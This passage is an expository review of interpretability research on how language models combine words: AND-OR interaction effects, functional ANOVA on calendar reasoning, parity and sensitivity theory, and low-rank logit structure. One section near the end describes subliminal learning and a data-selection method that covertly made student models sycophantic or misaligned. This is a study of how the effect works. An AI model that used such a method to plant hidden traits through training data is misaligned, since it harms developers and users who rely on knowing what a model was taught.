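The empirical claim is that few of the effects are large. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found this in networks trained for a range of tasks, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove it under general conditions. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, summarise three such conditions: the model has no interactions of extremely high order, its average output rises as more words become visible, and that output does not fall too sharply as words are masked.

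A sum of ten positive single-word effects meets all three conditions and has only ten non-zero effects out of a possible 1,023. A completely additive function can therefore be sparse in this sense.

Qin and colleagues report that the strongest 3% or 5% of effects are enough to match the output closely, but that can still be hundreds of effects. Their example, a question about which animal does not lay eggs, has 13 selected words and therefore about 16,000 possible AND and OR effects. Three per cent of those is about 490, compared with 13 coefficients in an additive surrogate.

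### A split chosen to be sparse

The outputs don't determine which effects are AND and which are OR. To decide, researchers split the output v of every masked prompt into two parts:

v(and) = 0.5v + γ

v(or) = 0.5v − γ

Lou and colleagues calculate AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. Each masked prompt has its own γ, so ten words give 1,024 free parameters for 1,024 outputs. An optimiser chooses these parameters to minimise the sum of the absolute effects. They also allow a noise term for every prompt, up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked prompts.

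The obvious objection is that this procedure looks for a sparse description, so finding one is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. The split can also hide additivity. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 when a word is present and 0 otherwise, then

z₁ + z₂ = (z₁ OR z₂) + (z₁ AND z₂)

The left side has only two single-word effects, and the right side has only two interactions. Both are exact, and each has two terms whose absolute effects add up to 2, so the optimiser's objective doesn't favour the additive description even when the model is perfectly additive.

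*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) partly answers this objection by openly presenting the split as a way to make explanations shorter without making them less accurate. That aim is reasonable, since short descriptions are easier to use. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* also introduces the OR effects to increase sparsity further, which suggests that the AND effects were already fairly sparse.

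This answers the objection that the procedure creates all the sparsity, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity between an additive description and one made of interactions. Running the same optimiser on shuffled outputs would help show how much of the sparsity comes from the fitting.

### Prompt sensitivity in 50 models

Qin and colleagues used AND and OR effects to study how formatting changes a model's behaviour. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats, which differed in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::". They recorded the log-odds of the correct answer against everything else. For each effect that was large in at least one of two formats, they then calculated

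|difference between the two effects| / average absolute size of the two effects

This ratio is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2, its maximum, if the effect disappears or changes sign. The average ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer changed between formats, about half the large effects changed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most large effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

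For example, in the question about eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Effects that involved few words were the most stable. Instruction tuning, larger model size and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the sensitivity score, mainly by making these effects more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were generally more sensitive than dense ones. The main conclusions also held for open-ended tasks and paraphrased instructions.

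The high scores may not mean that the reasoning is unstable. The score is relative, so a weak effect that falls from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 1.67, although the output has barely changed. Qin and colleagues found almost the same ranking of models when they varied the threshold for a large effect from 0.05 to 0.20, but that doesn't stop small changes from producing high scores.

High-order effects may also be unstable partly because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. If changing the format shifts every output by a small independent amount, a nine-word effect changes 16 times as much as a single-word effect. The AND–OR split could add to the instability, because a slight change in the outputs may lead the optimiser to a different description of nearly the same function.

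### Interactions that models share

Lou and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 16 models, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and the much older BERT, to see whether different models use the same patterns. They took 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia articles, selected ten words in each, and measured the log-odds of a next token to which both models gave a high probability. They counted a pattern as shared if it was among the large effects in both models and had the same sign.

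For each predicted token, a model had 2 to 22 shared patterns and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared patterns were stronger on average and involved fewer words. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score, even when the models came from different families. Lou and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be converging on common patterns of inference.

That percentage doesn't measure how much of the models' behaviour is the same. It compares the net total of the shared effects with the net total of the others:

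|shared total| / ( |shared total| + |non-shared total| )

Lou and colleagues report that positive and negative non-shared effects largely cancel. If these effects were +10 and −9 and the shared effects added up to 2, the score would be 67%, although most of the activity would be specific to one model. The researchers interpret the non-shared patterns as something like noise, but two effects that cancel in the full prompt may have a large influence when some words are missing.

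The count of patterns also includes single words, which count as interactions of order one in this programme. The shared patterns tend to be of low order, so some of the agreement may just be both models responding to the same words in the same direction. Boix-Adsera and Tessler similarly found that irrelevant details often pushed different models towards the same answer.

### How far this conflicts with high additive shares

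The AND–OR studies provide no direct evidence against high additive shares. They count effects or track their changes, and do not divide the output's variance between single words and groups. The additive fits that Kang and colleagues report can be compared more directly with the animal lists. For short inputs, the gain in R² from allowing pairs gives an estimate of the pairs' share of the variance:

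| Experiment | Single features | Pairs | Higher orders and unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of ten animals, Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Reviews of 8–15 words, DistilBERT | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Hotpot QA, 8–15 sentences, Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 25% | 37% |

The short reviews are almost as additive as the animal lists, even though their words matter to the answer and masking half the words leaves broken text. So masking single words doesn't always produce strong interactions. The longer reviews are less additive, but each length uses a different set of 20 reviews, so length may not be the cause.

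The contrast with Hotpot QA is much larger. Masking is a more plausible cause than the size of the features, because grouping words into sentences hides interactions within each sentence and would normally raise the additive share. The animal experiment swaps one fluent list for another, whereas the Hotpot QA experiment removes half the sentences, often including a fact needed for the answer. Sentences that repeat or can replace one another then interact, as they did in CUE-R's test on the same dataset.

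ContextCite also deletes half the sentences, and its additive surrogate gets high scores on Hotpot QA. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' results because ContextCite's score depends only on ranking the deletions correctly, which a surrogate can do while missing much of the variance. The two methods also use different scales, log-odds for ContextCite and log-perplexity for Kang and colleagues.

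So the high additive shares for irrelevant details don't carry over to questions about documents, at least when half the document is missing and the output is a log-probability. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the scale. Anyone with the recorded outputs could test this by converting them to log-odds and repeating the additive fit, without running the model again.

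## Calendar questions whose answer depends on a relation between words

For questions about documents, single sentences still explained over a third of the variance. Arora and colleagues study a task in which single words should explain none of it. A typical prompt says that a conference runs between 13 January and 13 March, and that this is the same time as between 13 May and a date the model has to complete. The right answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months in order, numbered from 1 to 12, the answer is

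D = C + (B − A) mod 12

where "mod 12" means that counting starts again after December. Earlier calendar tests stated the interval outright. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, for example, a 2024 paper which found that models represent months and weekdays on circles, used prompts such as "Four months from January is". Here the model has to work out the interval from A and B.

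Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first in 62.2% of prompts and among its top three in 85.4%. Guessing would give 8% and 25%. Arora and colleagues mainly report top-3 accuracy, because top-1 accuracy varies more when the interval is longer than about six months. Top-3 accuracy counts near misses as correct, so a model with only a rough estimate of the interval could score well. However, the main results across layers look similar on both measures.

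### Why a sum of separate effects fails

Keep A fixed at February, and let B be March or September and C be May or November.

| B | C | Interval from February | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | May | 1 month | June |
| March | November | 1 month | December |
| September | May | 7 months | December |
| September | November | 7 months | June |

The log-odds of June against December have to be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. If the log-odds were the sum of an effect of B and an effect of C, the first and last rows would have the same total as the middle two, because each pair of rows contains each of the four months once. A positive total can't equal a negative one, so this is the XOR pattern again, and no additive function gets all four answers right.

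Pairwise interactions don't help once A varies too. Changing February to August reverses all four answers, and the main effects and pairwise interactions cancel in the same way across the resulting eight prompts. If an ideal model's log-odds depend only on the correct answer, its additive share over all combinations of months is zero, and the three-way interaction accounts for all the variance.

This depends on the calendar being a cycle. If the months lay on a line and the answer never passed December, a model could give each candidate month d the score

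d · (C + B − A) − d²/2

For any given d, this is a sum of separate effects of A, B and C, yet the correct month always gets the highest score. So answering a question about a relation between words doesn't always require an interaction in the log-odds.

### Splitting activations instead of outputs

Arora and colleagues apply functional ANOVA to the activation vector at the last token, after each of the model's 32 layers. They run all 12³ = 1,728 combinations of months and repeat this with ten sets of incidental details, such as the name in the greeting and the day of the month. At each layer, the activation φ splits exactly into eight vectors:

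φ = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The calculation is the same as for a single output, so h_AB is the part of the activation that depends on A and B jointly. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a related split to separate position from content in image models.

The energy fraction measures how large a term is:

e(AB) = (average of ‖h_AB‖²) / (average of ‖φ − μ‖²)

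where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is a Sobol' index for vectors, and the fractions for the seven terms other than the mean add up to one.

A large interaction might have nothing to do with intervals. The mode fraction therefore measures how much of h_AB depends only on B − A. Sort the 144 vectors, one for each pair of months, into 12 groups by interval, and call the average of each group h̄. Then

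m(AB) = (average of ‖h̄‖²) / (average of ‖h_AB‖²)

The mode fraction is 1 if all pairs of months the same interval apart share one vector, so that January–March has the same vector as February–April. For random vectors it is about 0.09. For the three-way term, the groups are the 12 possible answers, and the fraction would be about 0.008 for random vectors. Arora and colleagues define the mode fraction with a Fourier transform, which gives it its name, and prove that the two definitions agree.

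Dependence on the answer D can appear only in h_ABC, because averaging over any one of the three months removes it. For the same reason, dependence on the interval can't appear in h_A or h_B. Arora and colleagues exclude prompts that repeat a month from their main results. These prompts have unusually long interaction vectors, which would inflate the mode fraction.

### From the interval to the answer

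From early layers onwards in Llama-3.1-8B, the A–B interaction depends mostly on the interval, and its energy fraction peaks at layer 15. Around layers 17–18, its energy starts to fall, while the three-way interaction rises steeply in energy and begins to group prompts by their correct answer.

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Arora and colleagues changed the last token's activation at one layer and let the remaining layers run normally. Subtracting h_AB reduced accuracy most at layers 15–17. Subtracting h_ABC reduced accuracy sharply after layer 17, and to near chance close to the final layers.

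The result at the final layers is almost mathematically guaranteed. The logits are nearly linear in the final state, so removing h_ABC there also removes almost all of their three-way interaction. The drop at layer 18 is more informative, because the 13 remaining layers could have rebuilt the missing term.

The replacement experiments kept only the mean and one interaction. Keeping h_AB preserved accuracy until about layer 17, even though this removed all information about C from the last token. Later attention heads can presumably still read C from its own position in the prompt. To account for this recovery, Arora and colleagues also tested the mean alone. Keeping h_ABC gave about the same accuracy as the mean alone before layer 17, but much higher accuracy afterwards.

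Arora and colleagues also removed the A–B interaction, h_AB, at layer 15 and repeated the decomposition at later layers. The three-way interaction no longer rose at layer 18. It regained some of its organisation later, but its energy stayed low. The three-way interaction therefore depends on the A–B interaction to form normally.

Removing a vector doesn't show which of its properties matter. Arora and colleagues therefore also steered the model, by adding the difference between two group averages:

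h̄(interval + δ) − h̄(interval)

If the model uses the arrangement by interval, the answer should move by δ months, so with δ = 4, July should become November. The logits shifted towards the new target, most strongly at layers 15–17. From layer 18 onwards, steering worked when it used the corresponding averages for the answer instead. These steering vectors equal differences between average activations, so researchers could have calculated them without functional ANOVA. The decomposition adds the evidence that the main effects and the other pairs are not needed.

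### Better accuracy with less of the activation

After layer 17, keeping only the mean and h_ABC gave higher top-3 accuracy than the unmodified model. The model's activations therefore contain a better answer than the one it outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other interactions may interfere with the computation in the last few layers.

But the replacement also removes all three main effects, so they could equally be the cause. For example, a model might tend to name the month right after C whatever the interval is. That tendency would be part of the main effect of C, and removing it would raise accuracy. Removing h_BC or h_CA alone made little difference, which is some evidence that those two pairs are not the cause. Removing only the main effects would be a more direct test.

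This isn't a ready-made way to improve a model, because calculating h_ABC for one prompt requires the activations for all 1,728 combinations. The additive terms predict most of the output in the animal lists, but here they contribute nothing to an ideal answer and may make the actual answer worse.

### Organised but unused

The B–C and C–A interactions are also each strongly organised by the difference between their two months. Yet removing either one barely changed accuracy at any layer, and keeping only the mean and either one did not preserve accuracy. Someone who looked only at their geometry could easily conclude that the model calculates C − B to answer the question.

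Control prompts suggest a different origin. In one, the model only has to name the month after C. In another, the three months are the dates of three talks, and the model has to give the date of the second. Neither task requires an interval, but the pairwise interactions can still have high mode fractions, though they have little energy. The three-way interaction stays close to zero in both mode fraction and energy.

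The statistics of ordinary text may explain this. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces circular arrangements in word-embedding models. A model could therefore learn vectors arranged by interval just from which words occur together.

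Removing the B–C or C–A pairs may also have so little effect partly because their vectors are shorter. In one set of prompts at layer 15, leaving out pairs that repeat a month, the A–B vectors were on average nearly three times as long as the B–C vectors and about twice as long as the C–A vectors. Removing B–C or C–A is therefore a smaller intervention, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the replacement experiments also support the conclusion that the model does not rely on these pairs.

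Other studies have found similar gaps between structure and use:

- Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined quantities such as digits and carries in addition and multiplication. Without preprocessing, they could decode the quantity from the activations in 89% of cases. But only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four of their tests, which also required a clear geometric shape, evidence that the shape belonged to that quantity and not a related one, and an effect on the output. They consider this count conservative, since each test has its own threshold.
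- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found three decodable variables in models that process nested brackets. Removing the directions for two of them, depth and distance, had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined performance.

A network can develop an interaction even when the task has none. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class had purely additive effects on the logits. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still developed a small interaction between the two, statistically detectable in 45% of runs, when chance would produce 5%. A non-zero interaction in the activations is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless an intervention shows that it matters.

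### Other models and concepts

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiments on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They used weekdays and musical notes as well as months, and also hours for the two Llama models. In every combination of model and task, removing the A–B interaction affected accuracy at an earlier layer than removing the three-way interaction, and removing the other two pairwise interactions had little or no effect. The change was abrupt in most models but took several layers in the Gemma models.

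The A–B interaction also transfers between concepts. When Arora and colleagues removed it from a prompt about months and inserted the vector for the same interval in hours, much of the lost accuracy returned, though the amount varied across models and pairs of concepts. The three-way interaction transferred less reliably, but it transferred better after they rotated one concept's vectors to match the other's. The vectors for different concepts may therefore be arranged similarly but point in different directions.

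Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found that activations transplanted from one question to another also have to carry the right operation. They disabled small groups of neurons in a Qwen model while it answered questions about one cycle, such as weekdays, and gave those neurons activations from questions about another, such as months. When both questions involved the same shift, such as two steps forward, the transplant restored 65 percentage points more of the lost logit margin than when the shifts differed. The representations were circular in both cases, so their shape alone did not determine whether a transplant worked.

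### The neurons at layer 18

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, offer a possible mechanism for the change at layer 18. They studied the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that state the interval, such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons do much of the adding. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it to 86%.

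These neurons show how a network can produce an interaction. Each neuron in this MLP computes two values from its input, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting month and the other on the interval, so their product depends on both jointly.

The conversion back to a month seems to be the harder step. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions perfectly when the sum is at most 12, but gets 36.3% right over all sums up to 96. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

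It is uncertain whether Arora and colleagues' task uses the same neurons, because they did not examine individual neurons and Feucht and colleagues did not study questions in which the model has to infer an interval. The two studies also describe layer 18 differently. Feucht and colleagues find ordinary sums there, with 2 and 14 still distinct, while Arora and colleagues group prompts by the final month. These descriptions may be compatible. Each month corresponds to at most two sums, so vectors that encode the sum could still have a fairly high mode fraction. Grouping the three-way vectors by sum as well as by month would test this.

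### How far the result extends

The calendar task shows that an interaction can carry all the information needed for an answer. Functional ANOVA identified which joint effects to remove and at which layers they mattered, so it can do more than score a surrogate. But Arora and colleagues designed the task to require a relation, so it can't show how often ordinary prompts require one. They also chose prompt wordings that each model could answer. Even ordinary arithmetic may work differently, perhaps through many separate heuristics.

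Additivity depends on the question and the set of prompts as well as the model. The result is therefore consistent with the high additive shares for irrelevant details, some of which came from a Llama-3.1-8B model.

Additivity can also differ between a model's activations and its output. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by different hidden rules. With enough context, the activations in some middle layers were close to a sum of one vector for the rule and one for the current token. But the correct prediction can depend on the rule and token jointly. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks can be enough to compute it. So additive activations in a middle layer don't establish that the output is additive.

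The method is hard to extend to longer prompts, as is the full enumeration of animal lists, because a prompt with ten months in it would require about 62 billion combinations. Finding a relation among a few words in a long document would first require another way to choose which words to vary.

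## Parity, and why transformers favour low-order functions

The ideal answer to a calendar question is a pure interaction among three months. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even, extends this pattern to any number of inputs. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, so you learn nothing about it until you know every bit. Transformers have great difficulty learning parity, and theorists have used it to work out which functions transformers learn easily. Their results partly explain why the high-order interactions in the animal lists are so weak.

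### Sensitivity and order

If we code a zero as +1 and a one as −1, the parity of n bits is their product, x₁x₂…xₙ, which is a single Walsh–Fourier term of order n. For two bits, parity is XOR.

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a formula that also covers graded outputs:

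s(x) = ¼ Σ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))², summed over all bits i

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(x) over all 2ⁿ strings. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every Fourier term that contains i and leaves the other terms alone. The output therefore changes by twice the sum of the terms containing i, and a quarter of the average squared change is the sum of their squared coefficients. Adding this up over all bits counts a term of order k exactly k times, so

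average sensitivity = Σ |S| · f̂(S)², summed over all subsets S

Dividing by the total variance gives the average order of the terms, weighted by their variance. This average is about 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B's lists of ten animals and 10 for the parity of ten bits.

| Function of n bits, for large n | Average sensitivity | Additive share |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0% |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | about 0.8√n | about 64% |
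| First bit | 1 | 100% |
| Mean of all bits | 1/n | 100% |

The mean's average sensitivity is low only because its variance is small. Its average order is 1, the same as the first bit's. Majority is a threshold applied to a sum, so a model could compute it with perfectly additive log-odds and show interactions only in its final choice.

### Why sensitive functions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin start from a gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had built by hand a transformer that computes parity, but training did not produce one, and a small change to one parameter of the hand-built transformer greatly increased its error. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, learn parity easily.

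The explanation has four steps:

1. In a string of n bits, an attention head typically gives each bit about 1/n of its weight, so flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n.
2. For parity, that tiny change has to reverse the output, so the network must magnify it. Large weights can do this. So can layer normalisation, a rescaling step that subtracts the mean of an activation vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero and the division magnifies small differences enormously.
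3. Hahn and Rofin prove that large weights and strong magnification can substitute for each other, but that together they must grow at least in proportion to (average sensitivity) / √(n log n). For parity this quantity increases with n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification.
4. Strong magnification requires the entries of a vector to be almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights usually destroys this near-equality. The magnification then falls, the sensitivity falls with it, and the network computes a different function.

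To measure this fragility, they add a random change of size ρ to the weights and average the squared change in the output. For a sufficiently wide network with outputs of +1 and −1, this average is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n once the strings are long enough, however small ρ is. For parity this lower bound is about 1, which is also the error of a model that ignores the string and always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity are therefore surrounded by weights with high error. Even a tiny change to them causes failure on sufficiently long strings, which would explain why transformers trained on short parity problems fail on longer ones.

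Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on the four functions in the table, using strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the minima became steadily steeper as the strings got longer. For the other functions, the minima were flatter by orders of magnitude, and length made little difference. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness rose sharply just as the error fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity at this length, though it is hard.

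The theorem applies to encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. But most current language models are decoders, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The theorem also describes where the solutions lie, not the path training takes. The evidence that the steepness hinders training comes mainly from experiments.

### Random and trained networks

Some of those experiments came before the theory. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, gave transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) random weights and measured their sensitivity, which is how often flipping a random input bit changes the output. For a Boolean function chosen at random, this happens about half the time. With weights drawn from a wide range, the transformers were far less sensitive than the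 LSTMs. With the smaller random weights people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

They then trained both kinds of network on 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both, but the transformers fitted the data with a much less sensitive function. The gradual rise also appeared on two sets of film reviews.

Hahn and Rofin linked this preference to the steepness of the loss landscape. For each random function of ten bits, they trained a transformer on some of the 1,024 possible strings and used it to label the rest. The learned function was less sensitive than the true one. They then trained new transformers on the complete table of each function, and those trained on the less sensitive function reached flatter minima.

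### A function that theory rules out and transformers learn

Average sensitivity leaves out how sensitivity varies from string to string. In June 2026, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied the strings with a sensitivity of zero, for which no single flip changes the answer. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings once the input is long enough. For N bits, width D and L layers, the number is at least

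N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

The result covers layer normalisation without the small constant that engineers add to avoid dividing by zero. A Boolean function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one string of zero sensitivity, so the result isn't just a consequence of most functions being insensitive.

Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A random draw of weights therefore has zero probability of computing parity at all lengths. But the same argument applies to the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues call both functions provably unlearnable for long enough inputs. Yet when they trained transformers on 100-bit strings, every model trained on the first-bit function learned it perfectly, while the models trained on parity failed.

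They point out that the proof only concerns sufficiently long inputs. For a network of width 512 with six layers, which is within the range they tested, their formula would guarantee about 10⁷⁵ zero-sensitivity strings at N = 100, but there are only about 10³⁰ strings of that length. The guarantee can't hold for such a network until N exceeds about 310, and it may not hold until N is much larger.

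The limit is stricter when the small constant is included, as it is in ordinary models. For any fixed weights, as the input gets longer, the output eventually becomes too insensitive to separate the two answers of any non-constant function by a fixed margin. Transformers do compute non-constant functions at the lengths people use, so a proof about infinite length can't show what they learn in practice. The failure on parity is better evidence because theory and experiment agree on it.

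Majority has exponentially many strings of zero sensitivity, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that randomly drawn weights have a positive probability of computing it.

### Low order is weaker than additive

Hahn and Rofin's bound constrains only functions whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the string. The XOR of two particular bits has an average sensitivity of 2 at any length, so the bound gives no reason to expect transformers to have difficulty with it, even though its additive share is zero.

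Bhattamishra and colleagues tested transformers and LSTMs on sparse parities, such as the parity of four particular bits in a 40-bit string, which is a pure interaction of order four. The transformers generalised almost perfectly on sparse functions, even when some training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs overfitted.

The theory therefore gives a reason to expect interactions involving a large fraction of a long input to account for little variance. It doesn't predict that main effects will account for more variance than pairwise interactions. If pairwise interactions accounted for all the variance in the animal lists, the average order would be 2 instead of 1.2, which would be just as consistent with the theory. The 87% share for main effects needs another explanation, such as the perturbations being weak or the details being irrelevant.

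These results may also not carry over from bit strings to prompts. The proofs average over all bit strings as if they were equally likely, but text is highly structured and a word has far more than two possible values. A template with ten slots is effectively a short string, since most of the prompt stays fixed. Hahn and Rofin say that a bias towards low sensitivity need not help on real data. Whether it does depends on how sensitive the task is.

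### Reasoning in steps

A transformer can compute parity much more easily if it writes down intermediate results. After reading bit i, it records the parity of the first i bits:

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ

Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input, so its sensitivity stays constant as the string grows. Hahn and Rofin prove this for a wider class of step-by-step computations. When they trained a transformer to compute parity step by step, the loss minimum stayed fairly flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

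The final answer is still an interaction of order n in the original bits, so a chain of low-order steps can produce an interaction of any order. The low-sensitivity bias of a single pass therefore doesn't limit a model that reasons before it answers. The individual steps aren't additive either, since each is an XOR. This is another reason not to assume that the additive shares measured on models answering immediately also apply to reasoning models.

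### Linear across prompts

A different line of work has found linear structure by comparing whole prompts instead of varying the parts of one. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables of logits. Each row is a prompt, each column is a possible continuation together with a next token, and the entry is the model's logit for that token after the prompt and continuation. A table has rank d or less if every entry is the product of two lists of d numbers, one for the row and one for the column:

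logit(prompt, continuation) = φ₁ψ₁ + φ₂ψ₂ + … + φ_dψ_d

The experiments used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations of 50 tokens each, on models including OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. Low-rank tables approximated the logits well. The size of the i-th component fell roughly as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7B. For OLMo-1B before training, α was only 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

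If α is above ½, a fixed rank gives a fixed accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas below ½ the rank has to grow with the table. Because 0.536 is only just above ½, the bound that Golowich and colleagues prove on the relative error falls slowly, as d^(−0.036), and halving the bound takes a rank more than 200 million times as large. They also note that α tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. The approximation is therefore well supported at the sizes they tested, but much less so for all possible text.

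Golowich and colleagues provide more direct support with a generation experiment. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, then wrote a continuation using only the model's logits for those other prompts. The results matched the model's real predictions more closely than an earlier training checkpoint did, even when the other prompts were random tokens. Finding the weights still required the model's logits for the target prompt.

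Low rank does not imply additivity within a prompt. Suppose a model produces random bits followed by their parity, with the final bit wrong 10% of the time. The bits so far affect the rest of the output only through their parity. Prompts of a given length therefore give only two distinct rows, and Golowich and colleagues prove that the rank is at most 2. Yet the log-odds of the final bit are +2.2 or −2.2 depending on the parity of all the preceding bits, which is a pure interaction of the highest possible order.

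Additivity does imply low rank. If the ten animals had additive effects on every logit, each row would be a constant plus one contribution from each animal. The table for all 10²³ lists would then have a rank of at most 1 + 10 × 199 = 1,991.

### Weak signals in training data

One explanation of how training data can change a model in unexpected ways also relies on low rank. Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning, in which a teacher model gets an instruction such as "You really love owls" and then produces sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although owls never appear in the data.

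Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general mechanism. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, set out its central assumption:

log P(response | instruction, question) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(question, response)

Here φ and ψ are vectors. Training without an instruction is assumed to change mainly φ(no instruction) and leave ψ nearly unchanged. Each number sequence came from a teacher model that prefers owls, so it is slightly more likely under the owl instruction than without it, and its ψ points slightly in the owl direction. Training on thousands of these sequences adds up small changes in that direction, so the student ends up behaving as if it had received the instruction.

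If this is right, ordinary data should work too. Logit-linear selection tests the idea on preference data, which pair a preferred response with a rejected one. It scores each pair by how much the instruction raises the log-odds of the preferred response:

score = [log P(preferred | instruction) − log P(rejected | instruction)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

All four probabilities are also conditional on the question. The method keeps pairs with high scores, discards any that are openly related to the target behaviour, and trains a student on the remaining pairs without the instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies it to existing datasets such as Stack Exchange with the owl instruction. Depending on the dataset's size, the cutoff keeps anywhere from the top 5% of positively scored pairs to all of them.

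*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used the same selection to build subsets of a real preference dataset that made students sycophantic or misaligned. The effects also appeared in students other than the scoring model, which supports the assumption that different models have similar ψ vectors. However, some sets of numbers had no such effect on a student under standard training, even though the researchers could recover the teacher's instruction from them. The effect appeared when they trained only the student's table of token vectors. How far weak signals accumulate therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

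This account sums over training examples, while the additive surrogate for an animal list sums over the parts of one prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler cite the work on training data. In both cases many weak influences combine into a strong one, but neither result implies the other. The log-linear formula allows φ to depend on an instruction's words in any way. For example, "You love owls" and "You do not love owls" can have opposite effects, and the effect of "not" can depend on every other word, while the log-probabilities remain exactly linear in φ.

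## Factual recall, arithmetic and attention heads: additivity inside the model

A formula can be linear in a model's internal vectors and still depend on combinations of words in the prompt. Similarly, every transformer adds its components' contributions together in the residual stream by design, so this sum is not evidence that a model's behaviour is additive in its prompt.

Suppose that one attention head specialises in capital cities. At the end of the prompt, it attends to the country's name if the prompt asks for a capital, and otherwise to a position that contributes nothing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses heads of this kind, one for each relation, to construct a transformer that recalls facts. In this invented example, the head adds 2 to the log-odds of "Paris":

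| Words in the prompt | Head | Rest of the network | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "France" only | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "capital" only | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| both | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In every row, the output is exactly the sum of the two components. But the output is also an AND of the two words, so neither word has any effect alone.

Components that aren't additive can also have an additive sum. For example, if one component computes the AND of two words and another computes their OR, their sum is the number of those words present, which is additive. In general, each interaction in the output is the sum of the same interaction in all the components, where it can cancel or be reinforced. We therefore can't infer the additive share from a list of component contributions, or what the components compute from a high additive share.

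### Facts from two kinds of clue

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda's *Summing Up The Facts* (2023) is an early account of additive components in a language model. They studied prompts that combine a subject (such as the Colosseum) with a relation (such as "is in the country of"), as in "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, and worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model.

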